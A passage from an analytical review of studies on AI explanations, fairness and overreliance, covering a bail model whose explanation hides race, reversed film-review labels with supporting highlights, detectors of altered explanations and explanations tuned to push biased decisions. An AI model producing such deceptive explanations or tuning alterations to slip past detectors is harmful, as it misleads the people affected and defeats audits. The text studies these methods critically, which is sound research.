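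A simpler reason for caution is that the software answered honestly when students asked about race, so some of them presumably learned what the first two groups had seen from the start. Someone who had removed race from a written explanation would have good reason to remove it from the answers too.

### Whether a nearly identical rule deserves the same judgment

One could object that the explanations didn't mislead anyone about anything important. In the two-feature case, the model and the explanation agree on the label for every person in the data, so nobody goes to jail because the model uses x₂ instead of x₁. On this view, if the rule in the explanation is good enough to deploy, the model is too.

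The answer depends on what makes a decision discriminatory. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, describes two traditions in American law. Under the first, sorting people by race or gender is wrong in itself, while under the second, discrimination depends on how the members of each group fare. Someone who holds the first view can consistently accept the explanation's rule and reject the model, since only the model sorts people by race. Someone who holds the second view can't do so consistently if the rule and the model produce the same results.

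Lakkaraju and Bastani treat rejecting the model as correct because nearly all the students who saw it rejected it. But such judgments can change. Nyarko and colleagues surveyed the American public, computer scientists and lawyers about algorithms for the same task, estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Most people opposed using race and gender. Support rose substantially, and by similar amounts in all three groups, after people read a short passage explaining that leaving these features out could put more Black or female defendants in jail. This can happen with gender, because a risk score that ignores it tends to overestimate how often women reoffend. So a model that uses gender doesn't necessarily harm women, and the judgment of 41 law students who had read no such passage may not be conclusive.

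The first reply is that a "nearly identical" explanation can still differ from the model in cases that matter. Consider a hypothetical 25-year-old man charged with a misdemeanour. He has no criminal record, no children and low wages, and he neither pays rent nor owns a home. The model labels him risky if he is Black but not risky if he is white. The explanation that 88% of students accepted labels him not risky in both cases. Black men like him are among the 1.8% of cases in which the explanation and the model disagree, so the explanation leaves out the racial bias that the students would have wanted to know about.

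An explanation's error rate can be small overall but much larger for a minority. The test data held a quarter of the records, about 8,000 defendants, and the explanation disagreed with the model on 1.8% of them, or 144 people. Suppose that 2,000 of the 8,000 were Black and that all 144 were Black defendants whom the model labeled risky and the explanation did not. Fidelity would still be 98.2% overall, but only 92.8% for Black defendants. Anyone who used the explanation to compare the groups would underestimate the racial gap in "risky" labels by 7.2 percentage points. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't break fidelity down by race, so readers can't tell how close the real case is to this one.

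Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the general form of this calculation in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. An explanation misstates the racial gap by the difference between its average errors for the two groups, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. They also measured the fidelity of explanations that nobody had manipulated, using data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average. These are the worst results among many combinations of data and method, but they show that high average fidelity does not guarantee high fidelity for every group.

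Even perfect agreement may not last. The bail records date from 1990 to 2009, and correlations between race and other features can change over time or differ between counties. If they do, people like those in the last row of the two-feature table would start to appear, and the model would treat them according to the prohibited feature, which a buyer who had relied on the explanation would not expect.

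If a rule without race gives nearly the same labels as a rule with it, the two rules also have nearly the same effect on Black defendants as a group and on white defendants as a group. Someone who rejects the model because of its effect on Black defendants should therefore reject the explanation's rule as well. None of the lists showed how many people of each race the model would keep in jail, so students couldn't judge that effect and could only look for the words "race" and "gender".

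The objection therefore weakens the claim that the students who said yes were wrong, but the wording still affected their answers. Students gave opposite answers about the same model because someone had chosen to show them different features.

### Fairness ratings and decisions about professors

Unlike the bail study, a larger experiment had participants decide individual cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations from a classifier. A third saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "she" and "husband".

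Both sets of highlights were genuine model explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on separate vocabularies, chose biographies on which they agreed, and used LIME to explain each classifier. The recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six errors followed stereotypes: three women professors were labelled as teachers, and three men teachers as professors.

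People who saw the gendered words rated the classifier's procedures much less fair than people who saw the job-related words did (2.54 versus 3.53 on a five-point scale). They also overrode its recommendations more often (p = 0.005), but the difference was modest. Gallaga's University of Texas article, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, puts it at 4.5 percentage points, or well under one biography in 14.

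The additional overrides didn't improve accuracy. People were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time. People who saw gendered highlights rejected correct recommendations more often than people without explanations did, and the share of overrides that fixed a mistake did not improve.

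Explanations still affected who suffered from the mistakes. Without explanations, people labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to 9.7 points, partly because people made fewer of these mistakes about women and partly because they made more of them about men. Job-related highlights widened the gap.

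The gap in error rates between two groups can shrink without people judging more accurately overall. In an invented example, people first mislabel 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, and later mislabel 35 women and 25 men. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10, but the total number of errors stays at 60. Whether that is an improvement depends again on what fairness means, because the errors are split more equally but five more men are mislabeled than before.

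People who rated the classifier as least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among people who rated it as most fair. The researchers asked for the ratings after the task, and someone who has just disagreed with a classifier seven times may call it unfair for that reason. The difference therefore doesn't establish that a sense of unfairness makes people override. Highlights were assigned at random, so comparing those groups gives better evidence, and it supports an effect of the highlights on both ratings and overrides.

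Like the bail study, this experiment paired identical outputs with explanations that showed different features. A seller could present the gendered classifier with the other one's highlights, and none of the 14 recommendations would reveal the swap. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that such explanations could manipulate reliance as well as perceived fairness. Nobody in their experiment saw a false explanation, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because participants could not see inside either classifier and so could not have been affected by whether the highlights were true. The small change in behaviour also suggests that a rise from 9% to 88% in stated willingness to deploy a model would not carry over to decisions about individual people.

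### True statements that hide a biased model

An explanation can conceal bias without containing anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate. Because 94.8% of candidates passed, predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate.

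The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy figures. The rest saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and the real exam results of three similar candidates. All the information was correct, but the researchers deliberately left out anything that would reveal the importance of race and gender. Showing similar candidates' real results instead of the model's predictions for them also helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

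People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and their overreliance was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. They also reported more trust than people who saw the barest display. The accuracy figures alone did not raise agreement. People who saw the barest display rated the model's fairness between races 3.9 out of 7, while both other groups rated it 4.8. The groups' answers about gender, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

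The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about 28 people per group and eight candidates. The fullest display also added several things at once, so it's unclear which of them persuaded people. But the experiment showed that a selective explanation of a discriminatory model changed decisions about individual cases, which the bail study did not show. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

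Sometimes bias stays hidden even though nobody has tried to hide it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. For some participants, the model used gender directly. For others, it used the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because the list included women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts of how much each feature had contributed, and they were accurate in both versions.

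People who saw a chart showing gender were more likely to call the model unfair than people who saw no chart. A chart showing the university made no significant difference to perceived fairness. The students who accepted the bail model's cleaned-up explanation had the same difficulty recognizing bias, because the explanation showed a feature that stood in for race instead of race itself.

Noticing the bias did not lead people to correct it. In both versions, people who saw the charts predicted repayment for fewer women than people who did not, and treated men and women more unequally. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise an unfair prediction. Schoeffer and colleagues found instead that gendered highlights made people resist stereotypes. The tasks and displays differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict. Showing people a prohibited feature, as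 two of the four bail lists did, may therefore not make their decisions fairer.

### Telling people about unequal outcomes

An obvious remedy is to tell people how the model treats each group. After the first ten loan applications, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The women's rate was about two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths that American guidelines use as a warning sign. Some participants also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applications.

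For the model that used universities, these facts together with the charts made people more likely to recognise the unfairness and led them to accept more women. Without the charts, learning about both the bias and the colleges changed what people thought of the model but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. All participants received at least the figures on bias between the two rounds, and all had just answered questions about fairness, so the effect of a second round alone is unknown.

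Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed people information about bias while they were making decisions. Forty-eight people without legal training decided whether to grant parole without help, with recommendations, and with recommendations plus a picture of the model's possible ethnic bias, in an order that varied from person to person. With the picture, their decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone. The improvement over recommendations without the picture was only marginal, and the recommendations were balanced between groups by design.

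Daish and colleagues randomly generated the amounts of bias shown in the pictures to control how often people saw high and low bias. The pictures therefore described no real model, so any benefit they had must have come from something else, perhaps from reminding people that a recommendation can be biased.

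## Reversed film-review labels with supporting highlights

In the bail study, people judged a model whose explanation left something out but whose predictions were unaltered. Someone who passes on a model's advice can also change the prediction. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2022) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan to a person she dislikes, blames the model, and makes up an explanation to match. To test whether people would believe a changed prediction, the researchers showed online workers film reviews with either the classifier's label or the opposite one, and highlighted words that supported the label shown.

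### Four combinations of prediction and explanation

Schneider and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether the label is the one the model produced and whether the explanation is the one a standard method gives for that label.

| | Standard explanation of the label shown | Altered explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own label | An honest report | A real label with its grounds hidden or distorted |
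| Changed label | A false label with the best case for it | A false label with a distorted case for it |

The bail model with the acceptable explanation belongs in the top right corner. A company might do this to hide an illegal criterion, or to stop competitors from learning how its model works. The bottom row covers people like the bank employee, or a doctor who replaces the treatment a model recommends with one that takes less effort.

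The film experiment compared the two combinations in the left-hand column. The paper uses its abbreviations inconsistently and in one place lists the changed label with a standard explanation among the untruthful explanations. Its sample figure clarifies the condition by showing the same review twice, labelled once as positive and once as negative, each time with highlights supporting the label shown. The reviewer enjoyed an old Warner film, praised the young actors and the comical touches, and complained only that Claude Rains was "grossly miscast" as the detective.

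The highlights came from GradCAM, a method that traces how strongly each part of an input raises the model's score for a given label. A sentiment classifier scores each review for both "positive" and "negative", so GradCAM can highlight words for either label. People who saw a reversed label therefore saw highlights of the words that supported the label the model had not predicted, much like the highlights for the second-ranked label in the two-sided explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested. Schneider and colleagues call such an explanation truthful, but it isn't faithful in the sense used here, because the displayed label came from a person reversing the model's prediction, not from the highlighted words.

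### A difference of 0.16 points

The researchers recruited 200 Americans with at least a high-school education through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 25 reviews, with real and reversed labels mixed at random, and rated their agreement that each classification was correct from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers excluded people who had spent less than five seconds per question or had given the same answer every time, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers.

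| Label shown | Average agreement that it was correct |
|---|---|
| Model's own | 3.74 |
| Reversed | 3.58 |

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if people had made no distinction between the real and reversed labels. The abstract concludes that deceptive explanations "can indeed fool humans", while the results section adds that people "have the capability to collectively detect" them. Both statements are based on the same two averages. People agreed with the reversed labels on average, since 3.58 is above the midpoint of 3, but slightly less than with the real ones. The gap of 0.16 points is only 4% of the scale's range, so an individual rating would be almost useless for spotting a reversed label.

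"Collectively" is also ambiguous. Everyone might have been a little less sure about reversed labels. Or 14 of the 140 participants might have rated them 1.6 points lower while the other 126 noticed nothing, which would give the same average difference. In that case, it would be odd to say the group could tell the labels were reversed, since only a tenth of the participants could.

The p-value depends on whether the test accounted for each person giving 25 answers, which are not independent of one another. The paper describes the test only as "a t-test of means". If the test treated all 3,500 answers as independent, the reported p-value would imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. That is close to the maximum possible for ratings with this average, about 1.9, which would require every answer to be either 1 or 5. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 1.2 points, the p-value would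 have been about 0.0001. So the researchers may have averaged each person's answers before running the test, which would solve the problem, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

### No group without highlights

People can usually tell whether a review's label is right by reading the review. Unaided people judged about 85% of beer and book reviews correctly. If the film participants also judged 85% correctly, and answered 4 when they agreed with a label and 2 when they disagreed, they would have given correct labels an average of 3.7 and incorrect ones 2.3, a gap of 1.4 points.

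Part of the shortfall comes from the classifier, which was right on 87% of reviews outside its training data. Reversing one of its mistakes produces a correct label. The paper mentions excluding the classifier's mistakes only from its software tests, so in the user study about 13% of the reversed labels may have been right and 13% of the classifier's actual labels wrong. That would shrink the expected gap to about one point, which is still six times the observed gap.

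The study had no group that saw reversed labels without highlights, so its results don't show that the highlights caused the rest. In the terms used for the clinical experiments, it measured E but not W. A false label alone might have been just as persuasive.

Some participants may also have barely read the reviews. The sample review is about 120 words long and has no punctuation or capital letters, so reading it properly takes around half a minute, but someone who spent six seconds on it would have passed the researchers' time check. A participant who clicked "agree" after a glance was careless, and probably not misled by the explanation.

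Other experiments have included the missing comparison with a version that gives no explicit explanation. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a route on a map marked with travel times, then recommended a different route, usually a longer one, and let them choose again. The two most persuasive explanations changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. One gave many true but useless details about topography and traffic signals, and the other compared the recommended route only with worse ones. Flattery ("your discerning taste") changed choices only 18% of the time, and a recommendation with no explicit explanation did so 10.7% of the time. However, that last version also ranked the routes by speed in a table, which gave people a reason to refuse, so the lack of an explanation may not account for the whole difference.

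In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on clinical decisions, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with incorrect advice when it came with a comparatively correct explanation than when it came with none. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also compared false labels on news headlines with and without explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no significant difference, but its 95% interval for the odds ratio of overriding wrong advice (0.69 to 1.20) was wide enough to include a moderate harm. So highlights may well have made the reversed film labels more convincing, but the film experiment itself can't establish that.

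### Consistent lies and omitted features

Schneider and colleagues also asked when an outsider could detect deception from the inputs, labels and explanations alone. They proved that some false labels are undetectable this way. Suppose someone takes an accurate classifier of cat and dog pictures and swaps its labels, so that every cat is labelled "dog", with highlights for "dog", and every dog is labelled "cat". An honest classifier trained on data with the two words swapped would give the same labels and highlights for every picture. An outsider therefore couldn't distinguish the two classifiers by their outputs, and would have to know what a cat is to recognise that the labels are wrong.

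The participants who read film reviews had the domain knowledge that the paper describes as necessary, because they could read English. A patient looking at a diagnosis or a loan applicant looking at a risk score may lack that knowledge.

Omitting a feature from the explanations is riskier for the deceiver. Two job applicants might have identical records except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the model recommends the man and rejects the woman, gender must have changed the decision, so explanations that give gender a relevance of zero are hiding its effect. The bail model would be exposed in the same way if the records contained both a Black and a non-Black version of the hypothetical 25-year-old defendant, whom it labelled risky only if he was Black.

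Such a pair is hard to find. More data helps a great deal, because 100 records make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 records make 499,500. But if the hidden feature always changes together with another one, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature proof, no amount of data will contain two records that differ in that feature alone. An auditor who can run the model on invented records can create the pair. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors this access.

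### Software detectors

For a more practical test, the researchers altered GradCAM's explanations in two ways and trained software to detect the changes. One method removed randomly chosen words that together accounted for a set percentage of all the relevance scores. The other multiplied each score by a random factor between 1 − k and 1 + k. With k = 0.25, a score of 0.40 could become anything from 0.30 to 0.50.

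Some detectors learned from examples already marked as honest or deceptive. Their accuracy rarely exceeded 60% when the alteration was very slight, compared with 50% for guessing, but it exceeded 90% once the alteration passed a certain strength. The abstract reports accuracy above 80% on "seemingly minor" deception, which is hard to reconcile with the 60%. The abstract's figure may come from the first version of the paper, in which Schneider, Handali and colleagues (2020) reported more than 80% for alterations of only 1%. Even in that version, the detectors did worse than guessing when the label was real and the noise was small.

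Reversed labels were a special case, in which a simple detector did better than a more complex one. The first version of the paper suggests this was because some detectors learned which label belonged with which text. The amount of alteration in the explanation hardly affected them. Because the software tests used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, a detector that could recognise a positive review could spot every reversed label without using the highlights. Repeating the classification like this is a sensible way to check a label, but it doesn't show that software can recognise a deceptive explanation.

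Marked examples are often unavailable, so the researchers also tried detection without them. They trained 35 stand-in models on the labels that the suspect system had given, explained each stand-in with GradCAM, and checked whether the suspect's explanations were unusually far from the average. If a word's true relevance score is a and the stand-ins' average is m, noise of strength k changes the expected squared distance from

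(a − m)²

to

(a − m)² + a²k²/3

Suppose a is 0.40 and m is 0.30. Honest variation then contributes 0.010. Noise adds about 0.003 at k = 0.25, which is easy to miss, and about 0.034 at k = 0.8, more than three times the honest variation. The experiments matched this pattern. On film reviews, the method reliably caught noise at k = 0.8 but missed some cases at lower values. It also reliably caught even small omissions. Squaring makes one important omitted word easier to detect than two words half as important, because (2m)² is twice as large as m² + m². A model's dependence on race would therefore be harder to hide if it came from one strong feature than from many weak ones.

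These results depend on how similar the stand-ins were in design. When the designs differed more, honest explanations varied more and altered ones were harder to detect. The alterations were also random, whereas a real deceiver who knew about the detector could try to stay below its threshold. Participants never saw altered highlights with a real label, so it is unknown whether they would have detected the alterations better or worse than the software did.

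### Explanations adjusted to steer decisions

The film experiment changed the label and produced highlights to match, whereas Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, kept the classifier's predictions and changed only the explanations. Their participants each saw 15 cases, with a prediction and a score for how much each feature or word had supposedly contributed. Some participants saw scores from LIME or SHAP, while others saw scores that the researchers had adjusted to push them towards a chosen answer, using data on how earlier participants had responded to explanations.

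In the harmful version, the chosen answer depended only on the group a person or text belonged to. Li and Yin measured how much participants' error rates differed between groups. A false positive is a "yes" when the truth is "no", such as predicting that a defendant will reoffend when he does not, and a false negative is the opposite.

| Question | Answer the explanations pushed | Effect compared with LIME and SHAP |
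|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Yes for men, no for women | More unequal false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | Yes if Black, no if white | More unequal false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Is this text biased? | Yes if Democratic-leaning, no if Republican-leaning | More unequal false negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Is this text toxic? | Yes if aimed at white people, no if aimed at Black people | More unequal false positives, but only marginally (p < 0.1) |

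Each group had between 59 and 92 people. Everyone working on the same task saw the same predictions, so these differences are better evidence that explanations influenced people than anything in the film study. The effect was less uniform than the paper's phrase "easily influenced" suggests, because it appeared on only one of the two measures in each task.

Li and Yin calculated a score for each participant and compared the scores, which avoids treating one person's 15 answers as independent. The scores are rough because splitting 15 cases by group and by correct answer leaves about four for each error rate, so a single answer can move a rate by 25 percentage points or more. Li and Yin also adjusted for participants' trust in the model, which they measured after the task. If the explanations had already changed that trust, the adjustment could distort the comparison.

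This may have happened in the toxicity task, where people trusted the model significantly less with manipulated explanations than with LIME's. Otherwise, ratings such as trust, usefulness and transparency did not differ significantly between manipulated and genuine explanations. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong. That is plausible, because the manipulated scores supported the classifier's predictions roughly as consistently as LIME's did. But the exit survey had no question about whether anything looked suspicious, and each participant saw only one kind of explanation. With 80 people in each of two groups, the comparison would also miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the ratings about half the time. The researchers later told everyone who had seen manipulated explanations that the explanations had been manipulated.

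Li and Yin also used the technique to help people. The chosen answer was now a best guess computed from the classifier's prediction and an estimate of what a person would have answered alone. People were significantly more accurate than with LIME or SHAP in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. These explanations were no more faithful than the harmful ones, so they are a real example of what Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined, a system whose meaningless highlights improve people's decisions.

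| Task | People alone (estimated) | Classifier | Chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 61% |
| Biased text | 55% | 80% | 81% |
| Toxic text | 76% | 86% | 86% |

The chosen answers were at most three points more accurate than the classifier's. On biased text, where people alone were barely better than guessing, explanations that simply persuaded them to accept every prediction would have achieved nearly all the possible improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people deferring more to a classifier that was more accurate than they were, as it did with the highlights on hotel reviews. Li and Yin also used a later round of recruitment for the people who saw the helpful explanations, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the gain.

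## Attention, the cost of checking and when explanations reduce overreliance

Li and Yin could push people towards right or wrong answers by adjusting the scores on the screen, which suggests that few people checked those scores against the case in front of them. Researchers disagree about why, and each account implies a different remedy. Some think that explaining a claim makes it easier to believe, and others think that an explanation distracts people from the case itself. Still others think that people rely on quick impressions unless something slows them down, or that they skip the check because it takes more effort than it is worth.

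### Explaining a claim makes it easier to believe

Psychologists studied how explanations affect belief long before explainable AI. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. According to the psychologist Edward Hirt, people in this research who explain how a hypothetical outcome might come about consistently rate it as more likely than people who aren't asked to explain it.

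In Koehler's account, a person who explains a claim has to assume temporarily that it is true and then consider how well it would explain the evidence. This assumption changes how the person sees the problem, weighs the facts and looks for more of them, and the person gives less consideration to alternatives. For example, the invented book review praises the cover and the first chapter but calls the rest dull. Someone who has to explain why it is positive will dwell on the praise, and may afterwards see the complaint as minor.

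The people in those experiments came up with their own explanations, whereas users of a classifier receive one. Tešić and Hahn write that receiving an explanation also raises confidence, and Gallée and colleagues cite the same psychology to explain why their radiologists tended to grow more confident in wrong ratings. But the radiologists could equally have grown more confident because they took a fuller explanation as a sign of a better model.

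If this account is right, people need a reason to consider the other answer. The two-sided explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested gave them that reason but did not make them measurably more accurate. The account also barely covers explanations that lower confidence, such as boxes around the trees behind a dog.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

An explanation can also give people so much to read that they overlook something odd about the case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best evidence, from four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but only some saw the formula used to predict it.

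The simpler version of the model used only two of the eight facts. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula on the screen was the model itself, so this explanation was perfectly faithful, unlike an approximation from LIME. The formula also showed the model's main flaw, which was that it ignored the number of bathrooms per bedroom. The model therefore overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

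In the first experiment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for that apartment than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, to match home prices in the rest of the country, and had the same result. A less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People who saw the model's wrong prediction estimated that price less accurately than people with no model, and those who also saw the model's actual formula did worse than those who didn't.

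On ordinary apartments, people who used the model were more accurate than people who worked alone, though they would have done better still by copying its price. Seeing the two-feature formula made them better at guessing what the model would predict, but it didn't make them follow the model's predictions more closely.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had drawn attention away from the odd floor plan. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing half of the participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One of the two odd apartments had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model valued it at $262,000 more than an ordinary one-bathroom apartment over twice the size. Without the warning, participants who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't (p < 0.001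 for both apartments), but seeing the formula made no significant difference among participants who got the warning.

As with the antidepressant recommendations, the two effects need a direct comparison. If the comparisons were about equally precise, the published test statistics imply that the warning shrank the formula's effect by about 2.6 standard errors for one apartment, which is good evidence of a real reduction. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the reduction was only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Each comparison also uses only one apartment, so recruiting thousands of people can't show how far the result generalises.

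Nobody measured where participants were looking, and other explanations remain possible. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's price before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the formula guessed better, so they started from a higher number. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the harm persisted, so a high starting number can't be the whole cause. The formula may also have made the price seem justified, as Koehler's account would predict, and a warning would counteract that too.

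In the third experiment, by contrast, the formula did no measurable harm. Participants estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates. People who have already noticed a third bathroom and thought about its value may be harder to distract.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested that idea more directly. They start from a common distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate reasoning. In their view, people decide whether to follow a system based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely weigh each explanation on its merits. A better explanation won't help if people don't read it, so the researchers changed when the advice appeared.

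Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated system identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer on their own before they could see it and revise. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses for the same purpose.

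| Result | No advice | Advice at once | Advice with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the system's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles cut overreliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%, but people who faced them still did far worse on these meals than people who got no advice. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best.

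The last row of the table is less encouraging, because people with obstacles caught more errors but were no more accurate overall. The system was wrong about one meal in four, so the published averages imply that people's accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. They seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, as people did with the two-sided explanations of reviews.

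All the advice in this experiment came with explanations, so the results don't show how much of the drop from 49% to 8%, if any, came from the explanations rather than the wrong advice itself.

The study offers mixed evidence that people dislike the designs that protect them, though writers often cite it for this finding. Participants rated the system as more complex when it had obstacles (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). But they did not find the task harder, and their ratings of trust and of wanting to use the system were only slightly and not significantly lower. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they did when it gave wrong advice. These correlations need not mean that obstacles made people dislike the system, because people who had followed it without noticing its errors would naturally think well of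 it.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that the obstacles mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the system was wrong, these people went from 2% to 11% correct at choosing both an ingredient and its replacement, while others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. For choosing the ingredient alone, the two groups gained 21 and 17 points, so the gap is much less clear.

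### Mazes and the price of checking

Following a model without checking may be a deliberate choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and that explanations in earlier experiments often took about as much effort to check as the task itself. For example, checking an argument about a law-school question takes about as much thought as answering the question. On this view, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than solving the task.

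The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Let b be the value to a person of a right answer, a the share of the model's answers that are right, s the effort of solving the problem alone, and c the effort of checking the explanation, all measured in cents. Suppose that solving and checking always reveal the truth. The person can then expect

- a·b from following the model,
- b − s from solving the problem alone,
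- b − c − (1 − a)·s from checking, and solving only when the check fails.

Checking is better than following when

c < (1 − a)(b − s)

The table shows this calculation for a model that is right 80% of the time. The costs are invented, and bold marks the best choice in each row.

| Situation | b | s | c | Follow | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, clear explanation | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | **9.5** | 9.4 |
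| Hard problem, clear explanation | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 | **8.3** |
| Hard problem, laborious explanation | 10 | 6 | 5 | **8.0** | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| The same with a larger reward | 50 | 6 | 5 | 40.0 | **44.0** | 43.8 |

When a problem is easy, people solve it themselves and don't need the explanation. When it is hard, a clear explanation makes checking the model's answer a better choice than accepting it unchecked, but an explanation that takes a lot of work to understand does not. A larger reward makes checking worthwhile even without a clear explanation.

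Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small mazes (10 by 10), the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance. In large ones (50 by 50), people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate overall. When the researchers instead wrote the route beside the maze as a list of steps ("left, up, right, up..."), overreliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone. The list contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace it square by square.

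The written routes did not raise overreliance either. If the mere presence of an explanation made a claim more believable, they should have made wrong exits more convincing, but people apparently ignored them.

In another study, each participant earned one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and followed fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. Eiband and colleagues had called for tests with higher stakes after their experiment with the diet app. This study is such a test, though its stakes are still far lower than those of a medical decision. In the last of the five studies, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

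The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that the highlighted route would reduce overreliance in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, but it did not measurably do so. They suggest that these mazes may not have been hard enough. That could be true, but an explanation based on effort can fit nearly any result if the effort is judged after the results are known. A stricter test would first measure how much effort solving and checking take, then use those measurements to predict how often people follow wrong advice.

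The maze task also made it unusually easy for explanations to expose wrong suggestions. Every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly broke the rules, whereas highlights on a review seldom contain anything that proves the label wrong. The most helpful version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true share who would sometimes follow one could still be as high as about 22%. A bigger problem is that a system able to detect that its own route crosses a wall could avoid suggesting that exit.

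By this formula, the better the model, the less reason people have to look for its mistakes. If the model in the second row of the table were right 99% of the time instead of 80%, checking would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.04 cents, compared with 0.8 cents before. Fok and Weld object to calling it a fault when someone follows a model that later turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the model. That is a fair judgment of the person, but b is the value of a right answer to the person who decides, and a patient or defendant may have far more to lose from a wrong one.

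### Null results and an average near zero

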